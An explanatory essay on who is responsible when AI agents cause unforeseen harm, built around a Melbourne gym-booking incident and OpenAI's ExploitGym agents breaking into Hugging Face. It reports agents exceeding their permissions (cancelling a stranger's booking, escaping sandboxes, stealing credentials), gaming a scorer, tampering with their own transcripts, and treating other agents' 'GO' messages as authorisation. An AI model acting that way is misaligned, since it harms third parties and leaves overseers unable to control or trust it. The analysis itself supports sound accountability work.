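# Assigning Responsibility When an Instructed AI Agent Causes Harm by an Unforeseen Route

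## When an agent does more than it was asked

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools to act on other computer systems, for example to fill in a form, send an email, run a program or cancel a booking. Whoever gives the agent its task usually names a result and leaves the method open, and sometimes the method harms someone nobody had in mind. Someone then has to work out who owes compensation, whether anyone committed an offence, and how regulators and researchers should record the event. Most of the legal rules for this are much older than the technology. In 2026, Solicitors Journal, a British periodical for lawyers, reviewed the court decisions on automated systems and found none directly about an agent of this kind.

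### The Melbourne gym booking

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported a small case that raises most of the difficulties in assigning responsibility. Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, was tired of competing for a place in his gym's popular morning classes. He had an assistant running on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools and messaging apps. The assistant used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, dates the event to 30 April 2026.

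Bird first asked the agent to book him a class. According to the ABC's text, quoted in part in Schneier's blog post *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent reported within minutes that it could book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed (months, by Bird's own account). Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It said it had tested this on the person in first position and the cancellation had worked, and added, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

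So the stranger lost first place in the queue and Bird moved up one position, which still left him two short of what he had asked about. He told the agent to undo it. The agent's reply, which The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives at length, began "Bad news" and explained why it could not. The gym's server refused attempts to make a booking or join a waitlist in another member's name, but it did not check identity for cancellations. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but not put them back. It told Bird that the only remedy was for that person to rejoin the waitlist in last place. According to PhoneArena's *Can't get a spot at the gym*, the agent then apologised and promised not to remove anyone else. Bird had it draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, read the draft, and answered "Yeah, send it," but nobody appears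 to have told the person who lost the place.

The published accounts disagree on whether the agent removed the stranger from the waitlist before or after Bird asked about it. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird asked first. In The Next Web's account, the agent had already made the cancellation, as a test, before Bird raised the subject. The ABC passage that Schneier reproduces puts Bird's question before the agent's report, but the report describes something already done, and the passage doesn't specify when. The order matters because, in The Next Web's version, nobody had asked for any change to the waitlist when the stranger lost the place.

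There is also some reason for caution about the whole story. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that Bird's line of work drew much public scepticism, and the blog post where he first told the story is no longer on his employer's site. The booking software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. The account therefore rests on Bird's word and the chat messages that the ABC printed. However, the details are technically ordinary, and a security firm later reproduced the behaviour with the same model.

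### From a goal to a series of acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, someone connects it to a second program, often called a harness, such as OpenClaw. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The user doesn't have to approve any step unless someone has built in a pause for approval.

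The agent therefore develops its plan as it works. If a request fails, it tries a different one, and if a request succeeds unexpectedly, it may take a course of action that nobody, including the user, had in mind at the start. In the gym case, this happened through the application programming interface (API), which a booking page uses to exchange commands with its server. A member using the website sees only the buttons the designers put there, but an agent can send commands to the API directly. If the designers enforced a rule on the page but forgot to enforce it on the server, the agent can bypass it.

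The request "Book me a class" specifies a result but not how to reach it. The agent could wait for the booking window to open and act in the first second, book early through the API, or free up a place by cancelling somebody else's, and the wording excludes none of these. This rarely matters with a human assistant, who already knows not to cancel a stranger's booking and would expect trouble for doing it. For an agent, that restraint has to come from the model's training, extra rules in the prompt, or a server that refuses the command. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow, a writer at the technology site TechRadar, now ends every prompt to an agent with a line restricting it to the options an ordinary user has and forbidding irreversible actions without permission.

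Bird, the agent's operator, wrote about this in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post that is no longer online. He said that in return for letting the agent act for him inside a real system, he got "power" but "also got blast radius."

The security firm Aikido's re-creation, published on 25 August, shows how much the route can vary under the same kind of request. Its researchers built an imitation gym application with the two flaws from the news reports: a one-week booking limit that existed only on the web page, and a cancel command that didn't check who owned the reservation. They connected an April 2026 build of OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 and held ten conversations with it, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. TechRepublic reports that the agent got round the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, five of them after the first message. In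 two runs it also cancelled another (fictitious) member's reservation. The researchers never told it to exploit a weakness.

A rate of two in ten complicates assigning blame. It is too high to call the gym cancellation a freak event, but low enough that an operator could run the same task several times, see nothing wrong, and conclude that it was safe. The rate is also uncertain, because Aikido tested one version of the software on one invented application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Its researchers expect that more reasoning would produce more refusals. They built the flaws from press accounts of the Melbourne case, so the test can show that Bird's story is plausible but can't confirm it.

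Anthropic had seen some of this general tendency beforehand. In the system card for Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's testing, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" over the previous model. TechRepublic describes this as taking risky actions without first seeking permission. Anthropic judged the increase too small to affect its decision to release the model.

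### The parties

Nearly every case like this one involves four kinds of party. The developer is the company that trains the model, here Anthropic. The operator is whoever runs the agent and gives it its task. Here that is Bird, but in a commercial setting it would more often be a company, and statutes tend to say "deployer" or "user". The third kind is the providers of tools and platforms. The gym case has at least two: the OpenClaw project, started by the programmer Peter Steinberger, which supplied the harness, and the company that wrote the booking software with the missing check. The victim is the gym member who was first in the queue, identified in the published record only by a user number.

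Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, gave the ABC much the same list of people who might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and even the operator of the vulnerable system. The cancellation went through only because the booking company's server accepted the command, but the company's possible liability is easy to overlook because it looks like a second victim. Steinberger's remarks to Information Age shift attention from the harness to the model. He said that "any harness" could have produced the same result and that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse.

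A company that tests its own model is both developer and operator. In the weeks around the ABC's report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their own models had got into outside systems during tests. In such cases there is no need to argue over whether the developer or the operator should be held responsible, but it is still an open question whether the company instructed the harm.

### What a negligence claim would require

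If the displaced gym member sued, the most likely claim would be negligence, the general civil claim for harm caused by carelessness, because the member had no contract with Bird, Anthropic or OpenClaw. The claim has the same basic parts in Australia, England and the United States, and the member would have to prove all of them.

The first requirement is that the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Courts readily find a duty where carelessness could physically injure someone or damage their property, but are much more reluctant where it could only cost them money or an opportunity. A person who lost a place in a queue would therefore have more difficulty establishing a duty.

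Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. To show breach by Bird, the member would point to the broad permissions and the lack of any approval step. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve what they do. But ASD (2026) published its notice applying this advice to the gym case on 11 August, so the notice is weak evidence of what a reasonable person would have known in April. Many people would also have considered booking a gym class a low-risk task. Breach by the booking company looks easier to show, because checking that users own the reservations they are cancelling is basic security. TechRepublic notes that this type of flaw ranks first on the 2023 list of API risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

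An act or omission is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The member would presumably have stayed in first position if Bird had not set an agent to work on the booking system, or if the company's server had checked the cancellation. This test covers nearly everyone in the chain, including Anthropic.

Proximate cause, also called scope of liability, is the legal limit on which of those factual causes count. It depends heavily on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of this kind. If an agent found its own route, much of the dispute would be about that question.

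The last part of the claim is damage, an actual loss that the law recognises. A place on a gym waitlist is worth very little, and the member might not have got into the class anyway, so a real claim would probably fail here if it had not already failed on duty. If the same events happened on a waiting list for surgery, the claimant would have a serious injury, and the outcome would depend on the other parts of the claim.

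According to Solicitors Journal, breach is hard to judge in these cases because it is unclear what reasonable care requires when the person running the system cannot reliably predict what it will do.

### Why the agent itself is not a defendant

If Bird had sent a human assistant who struck the stranger off the list, the stranger could have sued the assistant, and perhaps Bird as well. The stranger cannot sue an AI agent. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," Delaney told the ABC. A legal person is a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties. Software is not a legal person, so an agent cannot be a party in court, and it owns nothing from which it could pay damages.

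The main English document on the subject, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, as the law firm Pinsent Masons said of the consultation draft. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics that states how existing law applies to new technology, published this non-binding legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in July 2026. The final version concludes that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That conclusion is reassuring for victims in general but less so for those harmed by an unforeseen route, because the taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee,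 as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports.

Courts have some experience of looking to the people behind a machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone had been mistaken when trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market rate, with no human involved in the individual trades. A majority looked to what the programmer had in mind when writing the program. This works for software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided what it would do in given conditions, but it works badly in the gym case, where a court would find no human who had formed the plan. Nobody at Anthropic was thinking about this waitlist when the company trained the model, and on Bird's account he had not thought of cancelling anyone's booking until the agent told him it had done so.

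That unpredictability is part of how lawyers define AI. The taskforce's draft described AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that "autonomous" here means that the relation between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output.

### Instructed and initiated harm

A natural way to sort these cases is by who chose the harmful act. Harm is operator-instructed if the operator ordered or permitted the act that caused it, and agent-initiated if the agent chose the act without the operator's order or permission. If Bird had typed "cancel the first person's reservation", the harm would have been operator-instructed, and few people would hesitate to hold him responsible. If the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird had mentioned the waitlist, the harm was agent-initiated. If it did so after he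 asked to be moved to the top, the classification depends on whether his request permitted the cancellation, and people have disagreed about that.

The distinction between operator-instructed and agent-initiated harm seems to reflect a moral difference, but whether it matters legally is less obvious. Delaney told the ABC that liability would depend partly on whether the user had authorised the act and partly on whether someone could reasonably have anticipated the risk. It would also matter whether the people involved were acting in trade or commerce. Authorisation sounds like the same distinction, but anticipation is a separate test, because a person can have every reason to expect a harm they did not order. An operator who deploys an agent carelessly may be liable for an act the agent initiated, and a developer may be liable for one that an operator instructed. It is unclear whether the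 distinction matches any line that courts and legislatures already draw, or whether they decide these cases on other grounds.

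## Reconstructing what the agent did

Determining who chose a harmful act requires knowing what the agent did and in what order. In the Melbourne case, a timestamped log of the agent's requests would show whether the cancellation came before or after Bird's question.

An investigator has to preserve the transcripts and system logs, find out whose agent it was, build a timeline, and trace each harmful act to a run, which is one agent's attempt at one task. The agent's recorded reasoning is worth examining only after these steps. The best-documented example is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

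OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but agents escaped, contacted one another, and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to the benchmark or a related one.

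Both companies investigated, as did an outside team of two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published its findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

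### Preserving the records

Several parties held the evidence. Hugging Face had its platform logs. OpenAI had the transcripts and the message board, which the agents had improvised inside an internal store of software packages. More logs were on a cloud computer rented by a customer of the computing company Modal, which the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of those logs while shutting the agents out, and used them to work out what the agents had done.

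Cleaning up after an intrusion can destroy evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines. OpenAI deleted accounts the agents had created, disabled the parts of the package store they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. But it copied the message board on 20 July, and it saved the files that agents had left in an outside storage account before removing them. Those files later helped to identify the source of the attack. An older message board had already been lost when OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, and METR's team saw only one transcript from before that date.

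The model itself is also evidence, since an investigator could give it the same task and watch what it does. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity, which was a sensible precaution but prevented the outside team from querying it.

### Whose agent it was

Hugging Face had cut off the agents by 13 July without knowing who was running them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system. The company could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone could download and run without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

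On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

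The companies then compared their other evidence. Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. Shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password, and OpenAI took them to show only that a link was possible. The package store's network name is much stronger evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, after Hugging Face had gone about a week without knowing the source.

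Luck played a large part in connecting the two companies' cases. The activity that set off the alert was directed at OpenAI's own systems and, by OpenAI's account, played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the companies might have taken far longer to make the connection. A private person running an agent at home would probably have no monitoring tool. A victim who has only their own logs may therefore be able to prove the harm in full but still not know whom to sue.

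### The timeline

The main events, with times in UTC, were as follows.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet just after midnight. By late afternoon they are leaving messages for one another, and at about 23:00 one of them starts the main message board. |
| 9 July | Agents take over the Modal customer's cloud computer. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them to the board. |
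| 11 July | At about 04:40 a Hugging Face server returns confidential internal data to an agent. At about 16:00 an agent runs its own commands on a production server. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 many runs stop at once. Others gain administrator-level access to Hugging Face systems and download private benchmark data. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
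| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI receives the alert, matches its evidence with Hugging Face's, and discloses its role. |

The times on 11 July are probably accurate to within minutes. OpenAI's log entries put the two events at 04:38 and 16:07, and METR's team got nearly the same times from the transcripts. The two sources aren't fully independent, since the team relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. They differ on other points, such as the valid credentials found on 10 July, where OpenAI counts 14 and the METR report mentions two. METR's team could not explain why so many runs ended together early on 12 July, but suspected that an external process had killed them.

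The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended but not when each action occurred, so the team had to estimate those times. It looked for points where an agent saw the current time, for instance in a web server's reply, and spaced the actions between them evenly. As a check, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and most of the estimates were accurate. Even spacing is inaccurate when one action takes unusually long, so the method is more reliable for establishing what happened in a given hour than which of two agents acted first.

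### Tracing an act to a run

The transcripts show that many agents were involved in the attack. METR's team counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that went on to join the attack. Hugging Face's timeline instead attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to a single intruder, "the agent", which is a natural way to describe an attack that arrives largely through one hijacked computer.

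The team matched messages to runs by searching the transcripts for the actions that had posted them, which let them follow individual steps. On 9 July the agent that had started the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the other agents whether they had credentials. Another agent, 38148c, found some the next day, and early on 11 July it became the first to extract confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Others copied its method. That afternoon a third agent, JAN183411, ran the first commands on a production server and then began assigning work to the rest.

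No single run therefore caused all the harm, and most of those 700 agents joined something already under way. This makes little difference to OpenAI's responsibility, because it was running all of them. But agents belonging to different operators could meet on a shared service in the same way, and the agent that asked for stolen credentials might then have a different operator from the agent that used them.

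If the team had written its report a week earlier, missing transcripts would have limited its findings to less than a third of the relevant activity. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team sampled 15 messages about the attack and looked for their authors in that set, it found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates, for a total of around 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable agent. The published findings therefore rest on most of the relevant activity.

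Some gaps remain because sandboxes sometimes reset themselves, which erased part of the transcript and the agent's memory of the same period. One agent later found messages it did not remember sending. The team believes it has a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also altered some of the records. The team found successful alterations in about 7 per cent of transcripts, and all of them were small and obvious tests.

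### What the recorded reasoning shows

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a question people were asking the company: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" If the intruder were human, investigators would have to answer from interviews, emails and guesswork. An AI agent's transcript usually includes its chain of thought, which is text the model writes for itself before it acts, and the outside team had the full text for all 1,300 runs.

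Its clearest finding is that agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope". It then added that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, and decided to continue. The team found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

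The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. It comes from automated scans of samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from the earlier, smaller set, and from quotations from several other runs. This is enough to establish that agents often wrote such things, but not to estimate a reliable proportion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) prints similar passages, including some from agents that refused, one of which wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Refusal was rare, however, and a scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

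In OpenAI's account, an agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. By the definition used here, the harm was still agent-initiated, because the permission came from another agent and not from the operator. Someone reading only the first agent's transcript could easily think it was following orders.

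Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the chain of thought suggests this was only partly right. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct flags but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. (OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.) METR's team had an AI model classify the main reason that each of 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information on the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The team did not have time to check these labels closely and thinks the two motives often overlapped.

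Written reasoning can be accurate and still leave out the cause of an act. When an agent writes that it will join an attack because its peers are doing so, this may explain why it joined at that moment, but not why a remark about peers outweighed its own observation that the attack was unauthorised. Training may be part of the explanation. An OpenAI researcher told the outside team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with one another in some settings. OpenAI's own review found that probing systems outside the task became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had rewarded it. An agent does not remember its training, so such a cause is unlikely to appear in its transcript.

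There is little sign that the agents wrote their reasoning to mislead. The team searched for agents planning to disguise their chain of thought and found none, and some agents seem to have assumed that nobody would check it. The reasoning is still hard to interpret, though, as it is terse and full of private shorthand. The team marked parts of its paraphrases as uncertain because it could not tell what the agent had meant.

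### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Hugging Face had also used AI to read its logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so Hugging Face ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

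The outside team's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the humans did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler error was in an AI analyst's summary of how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

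The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR's report says the team noticed no deliberate deception by its analysts but could not rule it out. The team considered uncritical sympathy a more visible problem, since the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. This error matters for assigning responsibility because it makes an unauthorised act look approved.

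Outside investigators could not have produced a comparable reconstruction in the time available without AI help. Small harms may get no outside reconstruction even with that help, because nobody will spend six days and $400,000 of computing on a lost place in a gym queue. However, a case with a single agent and a short transcript should be far easier to read.

### Who sets the questions

OpenAI and the outside team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

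OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits. It acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

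I don't think this is a reason to distrust the team's findings about the agents, especially since OpenAI twice invited it back to fill gaps in the data. The larger problem is that the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach went, and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. A negligence claim against OpenAI would depend heavily on the safeguards and on what the company knew about its models. The fullest published account of those subjects is OpenAI's own report, which came out of a response that involved its outside lawyers. A claimant would need a court to order the company to hand over the underlying records.

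## Comparing the agent's route with its instructions

After tracing a harmful act to a run, an investigator can compare the act with what the operator told the agent. It is best to compare one act at a time, because an agent may follow its instructions for hours and then break them with a single command. Each act goes into one of five classes, illustrated here with variations on the gym request.

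| Class | When an act belongs in it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered | The operator told the agent to do it. | Bird types "cancel the first person's reservation", and the agent does. |
| Permitted | The operator said the agent could do it, or the instructions imply as much. | Bird says he doesn't mind who loses out, and the agent cancels a stranger's reservation. |
| Not addressed | The instructions neither cover the act nor rule it out. | Bird types "book me a class", and the agent cancels a stranger's reservation to make room. |
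| Forbidden | An instruction rules the act out. | Bird adds "leave other people's bookings alone", and the agent cancels one anyway. |
| Wrong target | The operator ordered this kind of act, but the agent had its facts wrong and did it to someone else. | Bird tells the agent to cancel his own Friday booking, and the system lists a stranger's booking under his name. |

The investigator can sort an act in five steps:

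1. Write down the act, its target and its time.
2. Collect everything the operator had communicated to the agent by then. Later instructions don't count, so Bird's demand that the agent undo the cancellation can't make the cancellation a forbidden act.
3. Look for a prohibition. A specific limit normally overrides a general order to get something done, so if a limit covers the act, the act is forbidden.
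4. Look for an order. If there is one, check whether the agent acted on the person or system the operator meant.
5. Look for permission, in the words and then in what they imply. If there is none, the instructions do not address the act.

Harm is operator-instructed when the operator ordered or permitted the act that caused it, and agent-initiated when the operator forbade the act or gave no instructions about it. An act against the wrong target fits neither category well, because the operator wanted this kind of act but not against this victim.

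### Actual authority

Courts have long had to decide whether a person acting for someone else stayed within the instructions they were given. In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It calls the person who gives the instructions the "principal" and the person who acts for them the "agent". In this context, the agent is a human being or a company.

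Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. The belief must rest on what the principal has communicated through words or conduct. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that the principal's communications imply, and to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instructions mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood them to mean in context.

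Suppose a shop owner tells a manager to get rid of the old stock. The manager probably has the authority to sell it at a discount and pay for an advertisement, though the owner mentioned neither. But the manager has no authority to sell it if they know the owner meant to give it to charity. They also have no authority to burn it, since no reasonable manager would think the owner wanted that.

This test does not apply directly to software because, under the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents in the legal sense. The test is still a good way to read instructions, because it allows for implied permission without letting the agent's interpretation settle what was permitted. The requirement of an actual belief is hard to apply to a model, since it is unclear what it means for a model to believe something. An investigator can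 instead ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from everything the model had received by that point.

This kind of authority concerns only the operator's wishes. Bird could not have given anyone permission to take a stranger's place in the queue, so an act can be "permitted" in this sense even if it wrongs the person it affects.

### Where the instructions come from

Task prompts often mix orders with statements of fact. A statement that the model has no internet access, for example, describes the environment and doesn't forbid anything. But a person who read it and then found a working connection would suspect that something had gone wrong.

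Standing rules apply across tasks. An operator can put them in a system prompt, which the model receives before the task, and a developer can train the model to follow them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident notes that the models ran without the company's usual system prompts, cyber safeguards or automatic review. Removing a safeguard doesn't permit the agent to do what the safeguard would have blocked, but whoever writes the task prompt then has to state more of the limits in it. It also matters who made a rule. If Anthropic trained Claude not to interfere with strangers' accounts, the prohibition is Anthropic's, not Bird's.

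Access can imply permission too. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants has allowed them into the house, though not into the desk drawers. But access is evidence of what the operator wanted only if the operator chose to give it. The missing check on the gym's server was the booking company's mistake, so it isn't evidence of what Bird wanted. METR found that the minimal permissions OpenAI's agents needed to install software also let them create folders, whose names they used as messages. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws, which gave them access that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

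Messages from other agents are the hardest source to assess. METR thinks the agents may have taken requests and assignments on the message board as instructions. Its team classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and 25 of those agents cited an assignment or a division of labour. The agents also developed commands on the board, such as HOLD and VETO. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. By 13 July at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that they could sign their messages. A signature can show which agent sent an order, but not whether it had the right to give that order. One agent can have authority over another only if that authority came from the operator, as when a company appoints one agent to direct the rest. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so messages on the board carried no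 such authority.

### The gym request

The ABC passage that Schneier quotes presents Bird's request about the waitlist as a question, while Axios presents it as an order. The published accounts don't give his exact words, and a request like "Can you move me to the top?" could be either a question or a polite order.

If Bird was asking a question, he wanted information. The agent had permission to look into how the booking system worked, but it answered by trying the command on a real person's reservation, which his instructions did not address. His instructions also did not address the cancellation if the agent made it before he mentioned the waitlist.

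If he was giving an order, he implicitly permitted part of the harm, because moving him to the top would push each of the three people ahead of him down one place. Removing someone from the list is a greater loss, and reordering a queue doesn't normally require it.

Section 2.02 covers acts "necessary" to the principal's objective, but only those the agent could reasonably think the principal wanted. Even if the agent had found no other way to move Bird up, that alone would not bring the cancellation under the section. A human assistant who found that the only method was to delete a stranger's place would have checked first. Bird's alarm afterwards suggests that he didn't want the cancellation, but this is weak evidence, since people often disown an embarrassing result. ASD described the method as one the user "didn't explicitly approve", which is true but leaves open whether he had approved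 it by implication. On balance, the removal belongs under "not addressed" on either reading, though this is less certain if he was giving an order.

### The dispute over Hugging Face

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, some security experts argued that the models had simply followed instructions. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said the model "was doing what it was asked", and Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity expert, made the same point. On this view, the fault lay in the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI's first statement gave the argument some support. It described an evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which, read alone, could describe what the agents did to Hugging Face.

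Critics of this view pointed to the public wording of ExploitGym's prompts. Under a typical prompt, the agent must run a particular program on a target server and save the secret value the program returns. The attack must rely on a given vulnerability for a meaningful step, so getting in through an unrelated flaw does not count. The critics concluded that the agents had violated both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. But OpenAI had not published its own prompts, so the critics had to assume that these matched the public wording or stayed close to it.

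METR's later evidence largely supports the critics. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified vulnerability and included a warning that any other approach would fail.

The agents' behaviour also makes little sense on Stamos's reading. They had worked out how to compute the correct flags about two days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the task had been to get the flags by any means, they could have submitted them and stopped. Instead they described an agent that had seen its computed flag as "poisoned", and looked for ways to make it appear that they had used the specified vulnerability, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought they were free to choose their method. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

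The class is still open to some argument. A warning that other methods will fail is a scoring condition, which is weaker than a direct prohibition. The warning also concerns how the agent attacks its assigned target, and METR's description mentions no instruction about other companies' servers. A literal reader could therefore say that the instructions forbade computing the flag but never addressed breaking into Hugging Face. I would call both forbidden, because OpenAI named one target and put the agents in an environment meant to keep them away from everything else. Either way, OpenAI neither ordered nor permitted the intrusion, and the harm was agent-initiated. OpenAI now describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

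Stamos and Woodward do have a point about the task. OpenAI ordered the agents to hack something, and it gave many of them an impossible job. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited with the specified vulnerability. METR thinks this drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But an impossible order doesn't widen the agent's permission, just as telling someone to open a safe with a key that doesn't fit doesn't permit them to drill through the door.

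Classifying the harm as agent-initiated does not clear OpenAI either. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) describe a similar split between people who saw a remarkably autonomous attack and others who saw "human hubris" in the decision to disable safeguards. The three lawyers think either account could support a case against the company under the main US computer crime statute.

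### Real targets in Anthropic's simulated exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was from April. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January.

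Each model had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, but here the flag belonged to a fictional company. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But the machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

These look like wrong-target cases. Anthropic had ordered an attack, and the models attacked real companies while apparently treating them as part of the exercise. The July report took roughly this view, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The September assessment withdrew much of that view, and Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

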